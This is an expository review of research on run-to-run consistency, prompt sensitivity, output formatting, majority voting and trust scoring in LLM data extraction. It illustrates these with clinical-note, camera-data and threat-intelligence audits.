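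The number of runs also matters. Suppose each field has its usual value in 99% of runs and one particular other value in the rest. Two runs then agree on the field about 98% of the time, as before. But the chance that ten runs all agree on it is 90%, and the chance that they agree on all 14 fields is 24%. The same extractor could therefore be reported as giving identical results for 76% of records in two runs or 24% in ten.

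The measurements by Atil and colleagues suggest a possible range for extraction, although they come from multiple-choice questions. If each of 14 fields were as stable as GPT-4o's answers about following directions, 95% of records would be identical across ten runs. If each were as stable as its answers about accounting, 0.3% would be. Copying a date from the top of a press release is probably closer to the first case, while judging whether an event counts as a kill-capture raid may be closer to the second.

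*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) tested GPT-5 on a task closer to extraction, turning written requirements into structured output. The model wrote test cases for 43 software requirements three times. Its success rate was close to 96% each time, and the researchers concluded that variation did not significantly affect its overall performance. Yet the number of valid test cases stayed the same for only 33 of the 43 requirements, and even then the test cases may have differed. A total can stay steady while individual results change, because gains on some items cancel losses on others. That may be good enough for someone counting raids per province, but not for someone who needs to know what happened in a particular raid.

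## Instructions that ask the model to be consistent

When two runs return different records, the easiest thing to try is adding an instruction to the prompt, such as "be consistent" or "return null if absent". The instruction can help only by changing the probabilities from which the program samples each token.

### What an instruction can change

The instruction is part of the input, just like the press release, so it affects the score of every token. The random draw still happens afterward, and at temperature zero, rounding can still reverse a near tie.

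A model told to "be consistent" also cannot check whether it is, because each request starts without the records from other runs. Two annotators in separate rooms would have the same difficulty if someone told them to agree but gave them no rule for doubtful cases.

The table returns to the release that names Argo district but no province. All the probabilities are invented.

| Added line | Badakhshan | Takhar | Baghlan | null | Two runs agree |
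|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9% | 0% | 51% |
| "Be consistent" | 75% | 19% | 6% | 0% | 60% |
| "Write null if the release names no province" | 3% | 1% | 0% | 96% | 92% |

The second line might make the leading candidate slightly more likely, as a lower temperature would, but it doesn't specify which province to write. The third line gives every run the same target.

Published tests of the instruction "be consistent" on its own are hard to find, so its effect could be large, small or nil. A developer who only needs the same document to produce the same record can store the first record and reuse it, without needing the instruction.

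### Variation within and between wordings

Suppose a team uses two prompts equally often for the same job. For a certain field in a certain document, wording A gives the right value in 90% of runs and wording B in 70%. Let Y be 1 when the value is right and 0 when it is wrong. The variance of Y then splits into two parts:

`Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | wording)] + Var(E[Y | wording])`

The first part is the average variance among runs with the same wording. The second measures how far the wordings' success rates lie from their average, here 80%.

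| | Right | Variance within the wording | Squared distance from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 90% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Wording B | 70% | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Average | 80% | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The total variance is 0.16, of which 0.15 is within wordings and 0.01 is between them. Using a single wording therefore removes only about 6% of the variance on average.

The team's choice of wording still matters, since A leaves a variance of 0.09 and B leaves 0.21. *Introducing HALC* (2025) tested 864 variants of a prompt for labelling comments and found the same pattern. The better prompts tended to give more stable results over repeated requests.

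When two wordings are used equally often, the second part equals a quarter of the squared gap between their success rates. A gap of 5 percentage points gives about 0.0006, a gap of 20 points gives 0.01, and a gap of 80 points gives 0.16. Keeping the wording fixed therefore helps little unless some wordings are much worse than others.

The example concerns one document. Over many documents, a success rate of 90% could also mean that wording A gets the same nine out of ten documents right on every run. Its results would then never vary between runs, and the 0.09 would come entirely from differences between documents. A study has to separate the effects of documents, wordings and runs to show what an instruction could fix.

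*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) similarly splits a model's uncertainty into the part that comes from paraphrasing a question and the part that remains when the wording is fixed. It argues that paraphrasing should account for a small fraction of the total in a well-calibrated model.

### How much the wording matters

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) compared prompts that differed only in layout, such as capital letters, spaces and the punctuation between a label and its text. In one extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B on a task differed by 76 percentage points between equivalent layouts. Across 53 tasks with ten layouts each, the median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 points. A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another, so a prompt tuned for one model may need retuning for another.

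In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. A program that searches for an exact phrase can mark a correct answer wrong because it is worded differently. Another common method, which Sclar and colleagues used for their main results, compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options instead of scoring the answer it would write.

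Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. When they scored Gemma-2 on a set of science questions by comparing option probabilities, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. On mathematics problems, accuracy also varied little between templates when a program that recognized equivalent expressions scored the answers.

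People then checked a sample of the answers. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence of stability, and it supports their case about average scores. But the answers to the other 27% changed between right and wrong at least once, as did the answers to 48% of the hardest science questions, which is a lot for someone who relies on individual records.

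Later work has found larger effects, partly because it changed more than the wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the text of standard tests without changing the right answers. The table gives the largest drop in accuracy for each kind of change, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
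|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra quotation marks, spaces or line breaks | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing did little harm except to GPT-5, while typos harmed all three models. In extraction, most typos are in the documents, where no instruction can prevent them. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step raised its accuracy, but typos, missing words and extra spaces still lowered it by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without the reasoning.

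Romanou and colleagues attribute about half of the variance in most open models' results to such changes, and over a quarter of the variance in the commercial models' results. The rest comes from some questions being harder than others. They ran each version only once, so they describe the share for the changes as an upper limit, since it also includes any variation between runs.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a far smaller share, 2.7%, on MMLU, a test both studies used. The two figures measure different things. Messing compared four carefully equivalent prompts, with accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and analysed the uncertainty of the average score. Romanou and colleagues included damaged text and analysed whether each answer was right.

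Averaging also makes variation between runs look smaller. In Messing's analysis of safety ratings, this variation was large for single items but contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the overall mean. With a fixed number of requests on MMLU, asking each question three times led to errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the requests for more questions and, once the questions ran out, for more wordings.

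*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) separates the sources of variation more directly. Prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of the output, and variation within a model for 11%. For the quantity of output, prompts accounted for only 4% and variation within a model for 34%. The choice of model explained more of the variance than either factor on both measures. Extraction is a different task, but these results show that a prompt can strongly affect one property of an output and barely affect another.

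### Correct values in an unreadable format

The objection to rigid scoring is weaker for extraction, because the program that receives the record is often just as rigid. If it accepts only JSON, a sentence before the opening brace can make it reject a correct record.

*PromptPort* (Kotte, 2026) measured how much this lowers scores. Six small open models had to turn 37,346 descriptions of photographs into records with six fields, such as the camera, the lens and the shutter speed, with null for anything missing. Kotte scored each model twice, first on its raw output under strict rules and then after a program had repaired the format. The scores are F1, and the last column gives the fraction of the repaired score that the model lost under strict rules.

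| Model | Strict | After repair | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | 0.685 | 0.745 | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.522 | 0.656 | 20% |
| Qwen-7B | 0.421 | 0.588 | 28% |
| Phi-3 | 0.284 | 0.398 | 29% |
| StableLM | 0.168 | 0.312 | 46% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.116 | 0.246 | 53% |

These losses only roughly indicate how often correct content failed strict parsing, because F1 is not a count of records. The repair program also standardized units and spellings, so part of the gain came from changes to the values themselves.

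Most of the failures were trivial. In 35% to 45% of them, the model had wrapped valid JSON in a Markdown code block. In another 20% to 30%, it had put conversational text around the JSON, and in 10% to 20%, it had added comments after the record. The remaining failures were missing fields, extra fields and broken syntax.

Worked examples in the prompt did not reliably help. With three examples, the best strict score fell from 0.685 to 0.599, although the gap between the best and worst models narrowed.

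Kotte then added a checker, a small language model that reads the description and a proposed record and estimates the probability that each value is right. The system starts with the best extractor's record. It keeps a value if the estimated probability is high enough, replaces it if another extractor's value looks much better, and otherwise writes null. Repair alone had raised the best score from 0.685 to 0.745, and the checker raised it to 0.890. Always picking the best available value for each field would have given 0.896.

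To achieve this improvement, the system sends every description to six models and uses a checker that Kotte trained on about 249,000 labelled examples from the same subject. A developer with that many examples could also fine-tune an extractor, although Kotte designed the system for people who can't change the models they use. The measurements cover only camera data.

Kotte argues that extraction fails in production because formatting is unreliable, not because models lack understanding. The results only partly support this. The best and worst models were 0.569 apart before repair and still 0.499 apart afterwards, so most of the difference between them lay in the values, which cleaning up the format could not fix.

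The choice of output format can matter as much as the choice of model. In Neveditsin and colleagues' tests on clinical notes, when prompted for any medical information, Qwen3-4B produced readable JSON for 95% of notes but readable YAML, another notation for structured data, for only 29%.

For hosted models, training and constrained decoding have largely solved the format problem. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that an older model, gpt-4-0613, followed the schema less than 40% of the time on a test of complex schemas. Training alone brought a new version of GPT-4o to 93%, and adding constrained decoding brought it to 100%.

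### Telling the model to leave a field empty

"Return null if absent" is a more useful request than "be consistent" because it specifies what to write. The closest direct test is Usman's instruction not to infer the mood. This instruction failed with most models when the schema required values, but it reduced made-up reactions from 39% to 4% when the models answered in prose.

Phi-4 was an exception when fields were required. Without the instruction, it invented a reaction every time, but with the instruction it returned null in every field. The schema didn't allow null, so Phi-4 followed the instruction by breaking the schema. Constrained decoding would have prevented the null values.

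Even when null is allowed, models are likely to fill in some empty fields. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026) tested models on handwritten forms, where a person can easily recognize an empty box. Most models left at least 85% of the empty fields blank, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, left 93% blank.

A prompt can also ask whether something is present in the text at all, which makes "absent" as valid an answer as any other. *Depth and Autonomy* (Sanaei and Rajabzadeh, 2025) describes a procedure for analysing a seventh-century letter about government. For each theme, the model first reports whether the theme is present or absent, and it must support "present" with verbatim quotations.

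### What definitions and examples can settle

Some variation comes from ambiguity in the task. If a prompt asks how many people were killed and the release reports "numerous" deaths, several answers are defensible, and different runs may give different ones. Strick van Linschoten's counting rule for "numerous" removes this ambiguity.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of stating such rules. They collected 60 requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and wrote prompts that each stated some of them. When prompts didn't state a requirement, the share of outputs that met it varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as when prompts stated it. Where the requirements didn't conflict with each other, the standard deviation was 7.9 points for unstated requirements and 0.8 for stated ones.

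The models often met unstated requirements anyway. They met format requirements almost perfectly in 71% of cases, but did so for conditional requirements in only 23%. Many extraction rules are conditional, such as using the dateline if the release gives no date for the raid.

Stating every rule can also hurt performance, which fell by up to 19% as Yang and colleagues put more requirements into one prompt. They got better results when a program tested which requirements the model already met and left those out of the prompt. But after a model update, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

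Adding even basic information to a prompt can make the results more stable. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the allowed labels. They ran the models at temperature zero, so almost all the variation in the table comes from differences in wording, not from repeated runs. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation over each set of ten prompts.

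| Base model and task | Minimal prompts | Task and labels stated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 43.6% (14.4) | 57.0% (0.6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, film reviews | 69.2% (7.3) | 85.4% (4.3) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, film reviews | 82.6% (5.1) | 77.6% (11.9) |

The last row shows that clearer instructions can also make a small model less accurate and less stable. Adding examples helped more in some cases. When Pecher and colleagues added two labelled reviews of each kind to the minimal prompts for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, accuracy on film reviews rose from 84.8% to 95.1%, and the standard deviation fell from 4.0 to 0.4.

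Disagreement between models can show where a definition is missing. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six models label 6,595 statements from tutoring sessions with an early version of a codebook, the document that defines the labels. For each statement, they computed how widely the models' votes were spread:

`D = −Σ_c p_c log₂(p_c) / log₂(n)`

Here n is the number of models and p_c is the share that chose label c. D is 0 if all six agree, 1 if all six differ, and about 0.39 if they split three against three. Experts then labelled some of the most disputed statements and explained their choices. A language model rewrote the codebook accordingly.

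The models matched the experts' labels on 64.9% of the test statements with the new codebook, and on 57.8% with the version the experts had revised over six months. Two automatic methods for improving the instructions, which used no expert input, did worse than the early codebook. The missing information may have been a decision that only the experts could make, about where one label ends and the next begins.

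Detailed definitions still leave variation between runs. Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, had eight models label 13,166 passages from interviews, three times each. Every label came with a definition, an example, and rules for what to include and exclude. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement D_o with the disagreement D_e expected by chance:

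`α = 1 − D_o / D_e`

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. When each model used a codebook it had written itself, alpha between its three runs averaged 0.76 for the least consistent model and 0.92 for the most consistent. So even with the same written rules for all three runs, 8% to 24% of the disagreement expected by chance remained. When all eight models used the same codebook, alpha between different models was only about 0.69.

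## Threat-intelligence reports: what extraction errors consist of

Security companies and researchers publish long reports about cyber attacks, and defenders want to turn them into records of who attacked, when, and through which software flaw. If a language model names different flaws in two runs on the same report, a company may patch the wrong one first. Two audits tested language models on the same public collection of reports, which covers campaigns by 86 attacker groups between 2008 and 2020. The 2025 audit measured how often the extracted entries were wrong, and the 2026 audit also examined what the wrong entries were.

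### Scores on full-length reports

Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 reports with an average length of 3,009 words. The models had to extract the attacker group, the campaign (the group plus the starting date), the codes of the vulnerabilities it exploited, and the attack vectors, meaning the ways in, such as an email with a malicious link. The researchers tried instructions alone, then added worked examples, and finally fine-tuned the models on 70% of the data. These are the F1 scores for Gemini:

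| Field | Instructions alone | With examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Attacker group | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Vulnerabilities | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Attack vectors | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

Mezzi and colleagues conclude that neither examples nor fine-tuning help much. Attack vectors are an exception, perhaps because choosing a label from a fixed list depends on the annotators' conventions, which fine-tuning teaches well. Fine-tuning made Gemini extract fewer vulnerabilities. Its precision, the share of extracted entries that are correct, rose from 0.69 to 0.81, but its recall, the share of correct entries that it found, fell from 0.90 to 0.63.

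The results for the other two fine-tuned models are harder to trust. The paper prints the same precision, recall and F1 for GPT-4o and Mistral in all four fields, which looks like a copying error.

The audit measured calibration only for GPT-4o, the only model whose token probabilities were available. With instructions alone, its expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.13 and 0.28, and fine-tuning raised the error for every field except vulnerabilities. Mezzi and colleagues call the models overconfident, but ECE alone doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low.

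The audit measured consistency by running each model ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed and calculating an interval for its average score. The widest interval for extraction was 0.02, for instance 0.58 to 0.60. The audit treats an interval of zero width as perfect consistency, but individual outputs can change while the total stays steady, as happened when GPT-5 wrote test cases for software requirements. The intervals may also be too narrow, since GPT-4o with examples in the prompt scored 0.72 on campaigns in the main test, outside its ten-run interval of 0.69 to 0.70. The audit therefore shows that total scores were fairly stable, but not how often individual records changed.

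### Why earlier scores were higher

Earlier studies had reported precision of 83% to 97% on similar tasks. Mezzi and colleagues compared the length of the texts in some of these studies with their own:

| Input | Average words | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 18 | 0.83 |
| Single sentences | 20 | 0.89 |
| Paragraphs | 106 | 0.88 |
| Full reports | 3,009 | 0.76 |

The 97% comes from the same study as the 106-word paragraphs, but it was for classifying attack techniques, not extracting names. A sentence about an attack seldom mentions more than one group, so a model has little chance to choose the wrong one. A full report may also describe the group's earlier campaigns and other groups that used the same methods. In an example from the audit, a model extracted everything correctly from one paragraph but added wrong groups and dates when given the whole report.

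That is a plausible explanation for the lower scores, but the table doesn't prove it because the studies also used different models, tasks and scoring rules. A better test would give the same model short and long versions of many reports.

The scoring rule alone can greatly change a system's score. In *Ranked by the Matcher*, Hakim and Song (2026) give the example of a system that extracts "APT29 uses Cobalt Strike" when the answer key says that APT29 deployed Cobalt Strike Beacon, which one rule would accept and another would reject. When they scored one fixed set of extractions under different rules, F1 ranged from 0.16 to 0.70. They could reconstruct the scoring rule from the publication for only five of 12 systems and benchmarks. The study that reported 88% and 97% was not among the five, because it doesn't state how similar two entries must be to count as a match.

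### Nearly everything found, and much else besides

In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) returned to the collection in October 2026 with newer models. The audit covers 354 campaigns described in 315 reports. It tested how well two cheap models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, extracted attacker groups, vulnerability codes and attack techniques, with OpenAI's flagship GPT-6.1 Sol as a comparison. The table gives precision and recall for the two cheap models on the 93 test reports.

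| Entries | DeepSeek precision | DeepSeek recall | GLM precision | GLM recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker groups | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Vulnerabilities | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Techniques | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.81 |

Across the three models, recall was between 0.81 and 0.99. Precision ranged from 0.03 to 0.34 when Qian included the reports outside the test set. The flagship model did no better on vulnerabilities, with a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.90.

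The models also wrote a confidence score for each entry, usually between 80 and 100 out of 100. Because so few entries were counted as right, the expected calibration error (ECE) of these scores was between 0.53 and 0.94, and the flagship model was again no better.

Much of the low precision arises because the answer key lists only the primary entities, such as the vulnerabilities that the attackers exploited in the campaign. Suppose a report names 15 vulnerabilities, of which the attackers exploited one. A model that lists all 15 has a recall of 100% and a precision of 1/15, or 7%. If the key listed every vulnerability in the report, the same output would have a precision of 100%. GLM listed an average of 15.1 vulnerability codes per test report.

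Precision for vulnerabilities was higher in the 2025 audit, at 0.67 to 0.72 with instructions alone, which Qian attributes to a different scoring scope. The two audits therefore don't show that newer models extract less accurately.

A low score under this rule still matters to someone who needs to know what happened in one attack. Better instructions solve part of the problem. When Qian asked for primary entities only, average F1 per report for attacker groups rose by 0.11 with DeepSeek and 0.17 with GLM. For vulnerabilities, it rose by less than 0.02. Limiting DeepSeek to three entries raised its precision on vulnerabilities from 0.06 to 0.38, but F1 per report hardly changed, so the model listed fewer vulnerabilities without getting much better at choosing the right ones.

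### Real names from the wrong context

Qian then examined a sample of 360 candidates, the entries the models had extracted. Annotators checked whether each one appeared in the report and belonged to the attack in question, and whether the model had linked it to that attack correctly. The sample deliberately included every candidate without apparent support in the text, so Qian weighted the results to represent the full output.

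The paper describes the weighted percentages as shares of the false positives, the candidates that are not in the answer key. But the percentages add up to 100% only if they include the candidates that match the key. The last column below corrects for this.

| Candidate | Share as published | Share of false positives only |
|---|---|---|
| In the report, but not part of this attack | 65.6% | 75% |
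| Part of this attack, but not in the answer key | 19.9% | 23% |
| No support found in the report | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Wrongly linked or unresolved | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Matches the answer key | 12.7% | – |

By either calculation, the models rarely invented anything. Most of their errors were background mentions, such as a vulnerability that the same group had exploited years earlier. About a fifth of the candidates belonged to the attack but fell outside the key's narrow scope, so they were arguably not errors.

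The two annotators were language models from two companies whose models were not under test. A third model settled their hard disagreements. Agreement was measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On whether a candidate belonged to the attack, the annotators' kappa was 0.68, or 0.79 without the borderline cases. But two language models can agree because they misread a passage in the same way, and no person has yet checked a sample.

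The finding that inventions are rare is better supported, at least for vulnerabilities. Vulnerability codes have a standard form, so a program can search the reports for them, and it found at least 99.7% of the wrong codes there. The 65.6% is less certain because deciding whether a code belongs to the attack requires interpretation.

This is consistent with Usman's finding that models often made up public reactions when the input contained none. The models had nothing to copy there, whereas a threat report is full of real codes and names. Checking that each value appears in the source would catch Usman's invented quotations but miss nearly all the wrong vulnerabilities here.

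### How often a value comes back

Repeating the extraction gives another measure of confidence. Qian ran each part of a report once at temperature 0 to get the candidates, then five more times at temperature 0.7. The self-consistency frequency is the share of these five runs in which a candidate appears. A vulnerability that appears in four of the five has a frequency of 0.8.

Qian compared this with two simpler scores: how often the name or code occurs in the report, and the model's stated confidence. The table shows how many percentage points higher precision was among the top-scoring 30% of candidates than among all candidates.

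| Model and entries | Self-consistency frequency | Occurrences in the report | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, groups | 17.9 | 36.7 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek, vulnerabilities | 11.8 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek, techniques | 15.3 | −3.4 | 6.6 |
| GLM, groups | 22.5 | 34.0 | 31.9 |
| GLM, vulnerabilities | 13.1 | 8.2 | 10.9 |
| GLM, techniques | 15.7 | −6.3 | 7.6 |

Self-consistency frequency was the only score that exceeded Qian's preset minimum of 10 points in all six rows. On the other reports in the collection, it fell short of that minimum for vulnerabilities with both models. Counting occurrences worked better for attacker groups, presumably because a report mentions its main subject repeatedly, but failed for techniques, which reports often paraphrase instead of using the standard name.

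Qian describes self-consistency frequency as free, but it takes five extra runs. Counting occurrences really is almost free.

These scores help a reviewer decide where to start, but the highest-scoring entries can still be mostly wrong. Among vulnerabilities, 17% to 19% of the top-scoring entries were right, compared with 5% to 6% overall. Among attacker groups, 11 of the 13 highest-scoring entries were wrong. On a newer collection of 30 reports, the scores still ranked entries usefully, but the old cut-off values no longer fitted.

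### One false sentence

If self-consistency frequency measured truth, it would stay low for a false claim. Qian tested this by inserting one sentence into each of 45 target reports and running the extraction again with the two cheap models.

| Inserted sentence | Result counted | DeepSeek | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links a fake vulnerability to the attack | Model links it too | 95.6% | 100% |
| Attributes the attack to another organization | Model accepts the attribution | 73.3% | 95.6% |
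| Mentions a fake vulnerability as unrelated background | Model links it to the attack | 26.7% | 4.5% |
| Retracts the true vulnerability | Model drops it | 34.1% | 76.2% |

The fake entries had an average self-consistency frequency of 0.892 with both models. Their average stated confidence was 98.0 with DeepSeek and 85.6 with GLM, about the same as for the true entries.

The first row of the table shows that confidence is a poor measure of truth more than it shows a failure of extraction. If a report says that the attackers exploited a vulnerability, an extractor should record it, and neither a model nor a person could tell from the report alone that the claim was false. DeepSeek's 26.7% is more clearly an extraction failure, because the inserted sentence explicitly said that the vulnerability had nothing to do with the case.

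### What a majority vote removes

Developers often run an extraction several times and keep the most common value. Take a field that asks whether the attackers exploited a particular vulnerability, yes or no. If each run is right with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least three of five runs are right is:

`P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵`

With p = 0.80, the three terms are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, totalling 0.94. With p = 0.30, they are 0.132, 0.028 and 0.002, totalling 0.16.

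| Right in each run | Right after a vote of five |
|---|---|
| 95% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 16% |

Voting moves the result towards the model's usual answer. This removes random errors on reports the model usually gets right, but makes errors more consistent on reports it usually gets wrong.

The probability p is specific to one report and one field, so an average over many reports can be misleading. Suppose a model is right in 95% of runs on each of 80 reports and in 20% of runs on each of another 20. Its average accuracy is 80%, and voting raises this only to 81%, because accuracy on the 80 easy reports rises to almost 100% while accuracy on the 20 hard ones drops from 20% to 6%. If p were 80% for every report, voting would raise accuracy to 94%.

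A misleading sentence makes a report hard in this way because the same sentence is in the input to every run. If each fake vulnerability had a 0.892 probability of appearing in any given run, a majority vote over five runs would accept 99% of them.

Voting can tolerate more errors in fields with many possible values. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that voting can succeed even when only 30% of runs are right, provided the wrong answers are scattered. If seven wrong provinces each appear in 10% of runs, the right one will win with enough runs. In a yes-or-no field, all the wrong answers are the same, so the right one wins only if most runs give it.

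A model's wrong answers often match one another, even when there are several to choose from. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. On difficult science questions with four options, the chance that two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B matched rose from 65% without reasoning to 77% with it. Reasoning also made wrong answers rarer, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, so the overall benefit of voting changed little.

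Average accuracy can hide the harm done by voting. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on the same kind of science question, with 64 answers to each question. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, but made it less likely to be right on 56.6% of the questions. The average still rose because large gains on a few questions outweighed the losses on the rest.

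High agreement is therefore weak evidence that the answer to a hard question is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed cases where GPT-4.1, an older model, had answered a hard question 50 times. In 77% of the cases, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement cases.

A second model can be a better check than further runs of the first. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 random samples. A detector based on disagreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, about as good as guessing or worse. But Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

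Those questions came without a document. When the document itself causes an error, two models can easily make the same one, as DeepSeek and GLM did with the fake vulnerabilities.

### Trust scores for single fields

Asking a model to check a finished record is another way to find doubtful values. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, describe such a method, called CONSTRUCT. Unlike VERDICT, it needs no labelled training examples and no access to a model's internal states. It sends the document, the schema and the record to a checking model five times in parallel, with different instructions:

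- One request asks for a score for the whole record.
- Two ask for a score for each field, one as a number and the other as a choice between five phrases.
- Two ask for a list of suspicious fields and then a score for the whole record. Each listed field gets 0.1 and every other field gets 0.9.

The score for a field is the average of the four results that concern it. If both direct ratings are 1 and neither list includes the field, it gets (1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.95. For the whole record, the program also converts each set of direct field ratings into a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply:

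`S = n / Σ_i (1 / S_i)`

Three fields at 0.95 and one at 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.73 but a harmonic mean of 0.17. The harmonic mean suits a record that is wrong if any one field is wrong. The program then averages the two harmonic means with the three scores for the whole record.

Even strong models produced many records with at least one error. On a test with 56 kinds of personal information, GPT-5 got 97.9% of the fields right but only 46% of the records entirely right. A score for each field can save a reviewer from reading all 56.

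Goh and Mueller report that CONSTRUCT distinguished correct fields from incorrect ones better than the alternatives they tested on all four of their datasets, using outputs from five models. The alternatives included making a separate request for every field, which needs far more computation. They did not compare CONSTRUCT with self-consistency frequency.

Both researchers work at Cleanlab, which sells trust scoring. Their post on its website, *Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs* (2025), uses the same tests to promote the company's product. They created two of the four datasets and corrected the other two. The competing judge used a general prompt that asked about helpfulness, depth and creativity as well as accuracy, while CONSTRUCT's prompts focused on errors. Some of CONSTRUCT's advantage may therefore come from better prompts. The code and data are public, so others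 can test this.

The paper also suggests that companies can have people handle 1% to 5% of cases and automate the rest. Its results don't support this for the test datasets, where 23% to 74% of records contained an error, depending on the model and task. If people reviewed only 5% of the records, most of the faulty ones would go unchecked, even with a perfect ranking.

CONSTRUCT's checking model rereads the document, so it can detect a mismatch such as 1,530.00 in the invoice and 1,530.50 in the record. Background mentions are harder to catch, because the value does appear in the document and the checker has to determine which event it belongs to. Qian tested this by asking the two cheap models whether extracted entries were related to the attack. DeepSeek answered yes for 93.3% of the true entries and 92.5% of the false ones that appeared in the report, so its answers barely distinguished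 between them. GLM answered yes for 87.1% and 50.1% respectively, and combining its answers with self-consistency frequency gave the best ranking of attacker groups in the audit. A developer should therefore test a checking model on some labelled background mentions before relying on its scores.
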